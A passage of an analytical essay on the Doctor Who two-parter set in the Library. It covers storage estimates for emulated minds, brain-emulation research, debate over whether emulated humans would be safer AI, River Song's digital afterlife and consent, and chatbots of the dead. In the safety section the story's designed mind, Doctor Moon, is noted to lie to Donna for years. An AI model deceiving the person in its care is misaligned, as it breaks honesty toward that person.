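| Electrical state of each compartment | 10,000 | 40 million | 1.3 million |
| Chemicals used in metabolism as well | 1 million | 4 billion | 134 million |
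| Every molecule | 310 trillion | 1.2 million trillion | 42,000 trillion |

Packed together, the 1.3 million drives would make a cube about eight metres on each side, so storing the visitors would hardly require a planet. The visitors would still take up much more room than the books. At a megabyte of plain text each, the Library's million million books come to only a million terabytes.

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because the core can rebuild the visitors' bodies, which would take more than a model of their neurons. Storing every molecule of 4,022 brains would take a cube of drives about 25 kilometres on each side. Whole bodies might need fifty times as much storage, but even that would fit easily inside a planet. Either Charlotte's computer is very inefficient or the dream uses far more space than it seems to.

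### Brain emulation since 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be an easier problem than computing speed. They thought a million dollars would buy enough storage for the electrical model by 2019, but might not buy enough speed until 2033, or until 2068 on ordinary computers. They concluded that full human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical model was detailed enough.

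Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Scientists have mapped every connection in the brains of several adult fruit flies. They have also scanned whole brains of young zebrafish, though people are still correcting the maps. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in the zebrafish projects. Computer models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour, and large computer clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons.

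Nobody has emulated a mouse, let alone a person. Researchers can't yet record every signal from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and they can't reliably work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. They also don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

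A human brain would also be extremely slow to map by present methods. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* cites a project on one cubic millimetre of human cortex, in which experts spent over three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Automation may remove most of this work, leaving physical scanning as the main obstacle and storage probably as a lesser one. Charlotte, however, runs out of memory first, and Zanichelli and colleagues name memory as one of the two main hardware limits on running large models, along with the speed of connections between processors.

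They also distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. River leaves behind both a diary and a screwdriver with her pattern in it, and by this standard the Doctor is right to run back for the screwdriver.

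### Would a human mind be safer?

Some people who worry about advanced AI have argued that an emulated human might be safer than a mind designed from scratch. The main reason, according to *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*, is that it would inherit a person's way of thinking. The same article warns that being emulated would be very strange and that nobody knows how a human mind would react. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, treats emulation as a possible step towards safe AI but doesn't think the world could stay at that stage. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a workshop that considered what would happen if one malicious person were uploaded and became all-powerful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation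 would be very helpful, but argues that research is much more likely to get only part of the way and speed up dangerous AI.

These writers discuss real technology, and applying their arguments to CAL is an interpretation. Charlotte has the human values that the optimists hope for. She saves everyone she can and is never malicious, but she nearly kills them all because she's a frightened child who has forgotten they're there. A calm adult might not have panicked, but might still have forgotten them with 4,022 other people talking. Secrecy increased the danger. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make brain emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, and CAL was secure enough to keep everyone out for a century, including anyone who could have helped. Doctor Moon, if we ignore Moffat's secret explanation, is the designed mind in the story. He stays calm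 and remembers everything, but he lies to Donna for seven years.

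## Whether being saved is a good ending

Early in part one, the Doctor tells Donna that he loves biographies, and she says that they always have a death at the end. In TARDIS Guide's transcript, he replies that you need a good death, because without death there would only be comedies, and that "dying gives us size." But at the end of part two, he dives down a shaft so that River's story won't end with her death.

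Until then, the characters have treated letting a ghost go as the kind thing to do. Proper Dave wants to switch off Miss Evangelista's ghost as soon as it speaks, but River refuses out of respect for the dead woman's last moment. Once the ghost can only repeat "ice cream", River asks whether anybody minds if she turns it off, then does so. The Doctor later tells the swarm that it should have the decency to let Proper Dave go. But he begs River's ghost to stay with him.

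Miss Evangelista's pattern was falling apart, and as far as River knew there was nowhere to put it, whereas the Doctor has a working pattern of River and a computer to plug it into. That justifies his running to save her, but doesn't show that the core is a good place to end up. Lux, whose family put Charlotte there, calls her existence "only half a life", though he adds that it's for ever.

When River says "Everybody lives" in the final scene, she repeats what the Doctor shouted at the end of Moffat's first *Doctor Who* story, "The Doctor Dances" (2005). A reader commenting on the blog Pop Classics (2013) pointed out that it was true the first time, and thought Moffat should have stopped when the Doctor walked away from the diary, which would have given River a good death by the Doctor's own standard. Den of Geek's *Doctor Who series 4 episode 9 review* complained that Moffat got as much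 drama as he could out of her death and then undid it with a "frankly ridiculous" rescue. Other critics thought the rescue didn't do enough for her. GamesRadar's *TV REVIEW* noted that everyone survives, some of them in virtual form, but didn't think the ending was happy.

### Colleagues and children

Nicholas Whyte wrote in 2009 that River was still dead and would spend an "ersatz afterlife" with her crew instead of the man she loves. In *From the Heart of Europe*, he asks anyone who has worked in a team whether they would rather spend eternity with their colleagues or their lover. He later withdrew his complaint about River's prospects on television, but not his objection to her afterlife.

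io9's *Doctor Who And The Dumb Girls Who Are Dumb OK* was harsher. The reviewer described River as "stuck mothering three little kids" for ever, two of them made of junk code and none of them ever getting older. The words "fate worse than death" came to mind, and the reviewer wondered why the Doctor couldn't think of anything better in hundreds of years. The review also says that River had shown no sign of liking her crewmates, which is unfair, since she defends Miss Evangelista's last moments and is upset to find that Anita is dead. The complaint about the children is harder to dismiss. One bedtime doesn't tell us how River spends the rest of eternity, but Moffat chose to end on it.

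The M0vie Blog's review of "Forest of the Dead" (2013) expresses the same discomfort but mostly blames Russell T Davies's years in charge, when marriage was the usual happy ending for a woman. Rose gets a copy of the Doctor to grow old with, and Martha and Donna both marry, while male companions leave without needing a wedding. Moffat's later heroines, including River, keep having adventures after they marry. The reviewer quotes River's reply when the Doctor objects that sacrificing himself is his job: "Oh, and I'm not allowed to have a career, I suppose?" This is a fair defence of Moffat's wider record, but River's career still ends a few minutes after that exchange, and the reviewer agrees that the context doesn't excuse the ending.

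The Pop Classics post describes crying at the episode but still calls the ending "unbelievably creepy". When the Doctor asks Anita if he can get her anything, she says an old age would be nice, but nobody in the core can grow old. Charlotte has already been a child for a century. The post is also written from a belief in an afterlife, and it describes the thought of a soul trapped in a computer on its way there as chilling. It suggests that the soul might instead go wherever souls go, and that the person in the computer is somebody separate. That would mean River isn't trapped, but also that the Doctor hasn't rescued her.

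### Consent

River chooses to die, but she doesn't choose to be saved. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of part two, she tells the Doctor that she has no chance of surviving and forbids him to change even one line of their shared past. She doesn't know what is in the screwdriver, because the future Doctor who gave it to her never explained it. The present Doctor can't ask her what she wants, because by then she exists only as a pattern stored in the screwdriver.

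The Doctor saved River without her consent, much as hospitals treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree. Her good humour when she wakes up suggests that he guessed right. But a patient can refuse further treatment after waking up, while nobody offers River a way to leave or to end her new life, and she has no body to go back to. The 4,022 visitors didn't agree to being stored either, but they got their bodies back.

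Charlotte's father decided to save her mind when she was dying, and Lux doesn't mention whether she wanted this. The Doctor decides to "seal Charlotte inside her little world" without asking her, although she has just been begging him for help.

Moffat includes one consent form, as a joke. Lux wants everybody to sign a contract making their experiences inside the Library the intellectual property of the Felman Lux Corporation. The Doctor and Donna tear theirs up, and River never signed hers. The contract would have covered everything River experiences after she is saved, since all of it happens inside the Library, on equipment that Lux's family built.

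The plot of Amazon's comedy series *Upload*, which began in 2020, is based on this sort of arrangement. Nathan, who may be dying after a car crash, enters a company's digital heaven because his girlfriend Ingrid presses him to sign. Bhargava's chapter on the series, also titled *Upload*, describes how Ingrid pays for his account, threatens to delete it when he displeases her, and calls him her property. Poorer residents freeze when their monthly data runs out. One boy can't grow up because his family can't afford the upgrade. Charlotte, whose family could afford a planet, hasn't grown up either.

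### Who looks after the computer?

Dale Smith calls the story's simulation "uncomplicatedly positive" in a passage of his 2024 book quoted by From the Heart of Europe. But he adds that the saved people can live only as long as there is a Lux family willing to keep the hardware running.

The Doctor has given the planet to the Vashta Nerada, which makes the core very difficult to repair, and he has no plan for anyone to return. A Lux engineer would have to get past a million million carnivores to reach it.

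The Library nearly destroyed itself because Charlotte panicked, not because its power failed, and if she panics again, nobody outside will be there to help. Otherwise, the core may not need an engineer. The Doctor says in part one that the Library's power cells will "outburn the sun", and the computer had already kept itself going for a century behind its seals, with Doctor Moon's help. Charlotte also tells River that the Doctor has fixed the data core.

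This time, however, Charlotte has companions who know where they are. If her state of mind keeps the planet from exploding, then looking after her, as River does when she puts her to bed, is the most important job in the Library. River might not have chosen it, but it's a better job than io9 gave her credit for.

### River's later stories

Five years later, Moffat had River complain about the ending. In "The Name of the Doctor" (2013), River joins a conference call that some of the Doctor's friends hold in a dream, and stays linked to the mind of his companion Clara. She helps Clara escape danger on Trenzalore, where the Doctor will be buried, and opens his tomb by speaking his name. Unaffiliated Critic's *Doctor Who 10×06* (2017) quotes what River tells Clara about the Library. She says the Doctor saved her to a database, left her "like a book on a shelf" and didn't say goodbye, because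 he doesn't like endings.

River can talk to people outside the core, which makes the abandoned planet less of a prison. But she sounds sad, and the Doctor tells her that she's an echo who should have faded by now. According to Tardis Wiki's *River Song*, the echo wanted a true goodbye and persisted until she got one. As with Miss Evangelista, a good ending for a ghost here is a kind word and permission to go.

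"The Husbands of River Song", the 2015 Christmas special, shows the last evening River described while wiring herself into the computer. The Doctor takes her to Darillium, where a night lasts twenty-four years, and gives her the screwdriver. This somewhat weakens Whyte's objection, since River has a long time with the man she loves before she spends eternity with her colleagues. She tells the Doctor that living happily ever after doesn't have to mean for ever, only "a little time". *Happy Ever After Doesn't Mean Forever* (2015), a review on Tor.com, takes its title from that speech. If she's right, her life has a happy ending before she reaches the Library, and it matters less what the core is like.

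Eruditorum Press' *River, You Know My Name (The Husbands of River Song)* argues that Moffat had two things left to put right: River's fate in the computer and the trip to Darillium, which he had covered in a three-minute farce on a DVD. It argues that he was probably right to revise the trip instead of resurrecting River, which would have been an awkward change to leave to Chris Chibnall, the next head writer.

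The special also comes close to showing that River consents. She tells the Doctor that if this is their last night, she expects him to "find a way round it", as he always does, and he has already given her the way round it. She evidently wants to be rescued, though she doesn't know that being rescued means being saved to a hard drive. The Doctor has twenty-four years to tell her, but she still doesn't know when she arrives at the Library.

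Big Finish, which makes *Doctor Who* audio plays, has since given River adventures after her death, so her afterlife is no longer limited to putting children to bed, whatever its other faults. In 2022 it announced a set of plays under the headline "The Data Ghost of River Song", and Harry Peacock returned as Proper Dave in one of them, "Firewall". *The Death and Life of River Song*, a series about her life as a data ghost, began in August 2024 with Kingston in the role. In the second set, from 2025, she meets Ace and Tegan, two companions from the programme in the 1980s.

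### Moffat's other stored minds

Moffat often returned to stored minds, usually with a more sinister purpose for the storage. In "Dark Water" (2014) and its second part, "Death in Heaven", the dead wake up in a city they take for the afterlife. It's really a hard drive belonging to Missy, an old enemy of the Doctor, who wants to strip out their emotions and return them to their corpses as an army of Cybermen. Returning to their bodies is the worst part of the process for Missy's dead, while it rescues the Library's visitors.

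"Extremis" (2017) concerns copies of living people. Alien Monks have built a simulation of the Earth to practise invading it, and a book in the Vatican reveals this to its readers, who kill themselves. The simulated Doctor describes them as escaping. He despairs too, until he remembers a passage about virtue from River's diary and sends a warning to the real Doctor.

The Monks' far more convincing world in "Extremis" drove people to suicide, so Unaffiliated Critic asked whether River is in a kind of hell. The reviewer hoped that Moffat would release her and lay her to rest. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Library, because the people in "Extremis" find out that they have never been real and that their whole world exists to help an invasion. River knows from the start where she is, and the people who put her there meant well. But the reviewer also worried that she would be bored, and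 good intentions wouldn't prevent that.

"Twice Upon a Time" (2017) is much gentler. A project from the far future lifts people out of time just before they die, copies their memories and puts them back to die. The copies can speak through glass bodies. The Doctor looks for an evil plan and finds none, although he doubts that the copy of his friend Bill is really her. Nobody here has to choose between "Dying gives us size" and "Everybody lives", because people still die but their lives are remembered.

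In "Boom" (2024), storing the dead starts as a harm and ends up being useful. Automated ambulances on a battlefield kill patients whose treatment would cost too much. As Frame Rated's *Doctor Who, 14.3* describes it, the machines then "smelt" the dead into canisters, each with an AI hologram of the person. According to Tardis Musings (2025), the hologram of a dead soldier, Vater, hacks into the ambulances' systems, proves that his own side's weapons have caused every casualty, and gets the ambulances reprogrammed. Moffat clearly finds the product horrible, but he lets Vater's young daughter, Splice, keep the hologram.

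### Chatbots of the dead

Some companies already sell something like Vater's hologram. Bhargava names HereAfter and StoryFile as examples. Customers typically supply recordings and pictures while they're alive, and after they die a digital avatar imitates their appearance, voice and laughter. Bhargava calls this symbolic immortality because it helps the living communicate and grieve but doesn't continue the dead person's existence.

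Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, take a similar distinction from Anna Puzio. "Weak" immortality is a program that imitates a dead person using the emails, social media posts, voice recordings and other data they left behind. "Strong" immortality is uploading, in which the person's own consciousness is supposed to continue in a computer. A chatbot can become more convincing without becoming an upload, because behaving like somebody doesn't require having their experiences, or any experiences.

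A data ghost is closer to the strong kind, at least at first. The relay takes its impression from the mind itself, not from old messages, and Miss Evangelista's ghost can worry about something new, such as whether Donna will keep a secret. By the time it repeats "ice cream", it's no better than a recording. The closest thing to a chatbot in the story is Anita after her death, when the swarm uses her relay to make up new sentences in her voice. River doesn't notice the difference, but the words don't come from Anita, just as a chatbot's words don't come from the dead person it imitates.

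Firms present these services as a comfort. That view has respectable support from some psychologists, who think mourners do better to keep a bond with the dead than to cut it. But a chatbot replies, unlike a gravestone or a photo album, and Nairn and Bhargava report an argument by Belén Jiménez-Alonso and Ignacio Brescó de Luna that people who talk to one may come to depend on its replies. If they use it to avoid accepting the death, it could prolong their grief.

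Nairn and Bhargava also studied public views of digital immortality, sorting 1,012 YouTube comments on the 2021 documentary *Artificial Immortality* by theme. Many commenters were sceptical, some drew on religious beliefs, and others wrote about people they had lost. Most regarded digital immortality as a simulation rather than a continuation of the person, so they would probably agree with the Pop Classics reader who insisted that River Song is dead. But the study covered only people who chose to comment on a film. It didn't follow mourners who used a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot's replies help them or prolong their grief.

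The upkeep problem exists here too, although it affects the living. The researcher Debra Bassett uses the term "second loss" for the distress of mourners who lose access to someone's digital remains because a company deletes them, starts charging for them or lets the technology become obsolete. Consent is also a problem, because relatives can have enough messages and recordings to build a chatbot of someone who never wanted one. One legal proposal, a "do not bot me" clause, would let people refuse in advance.
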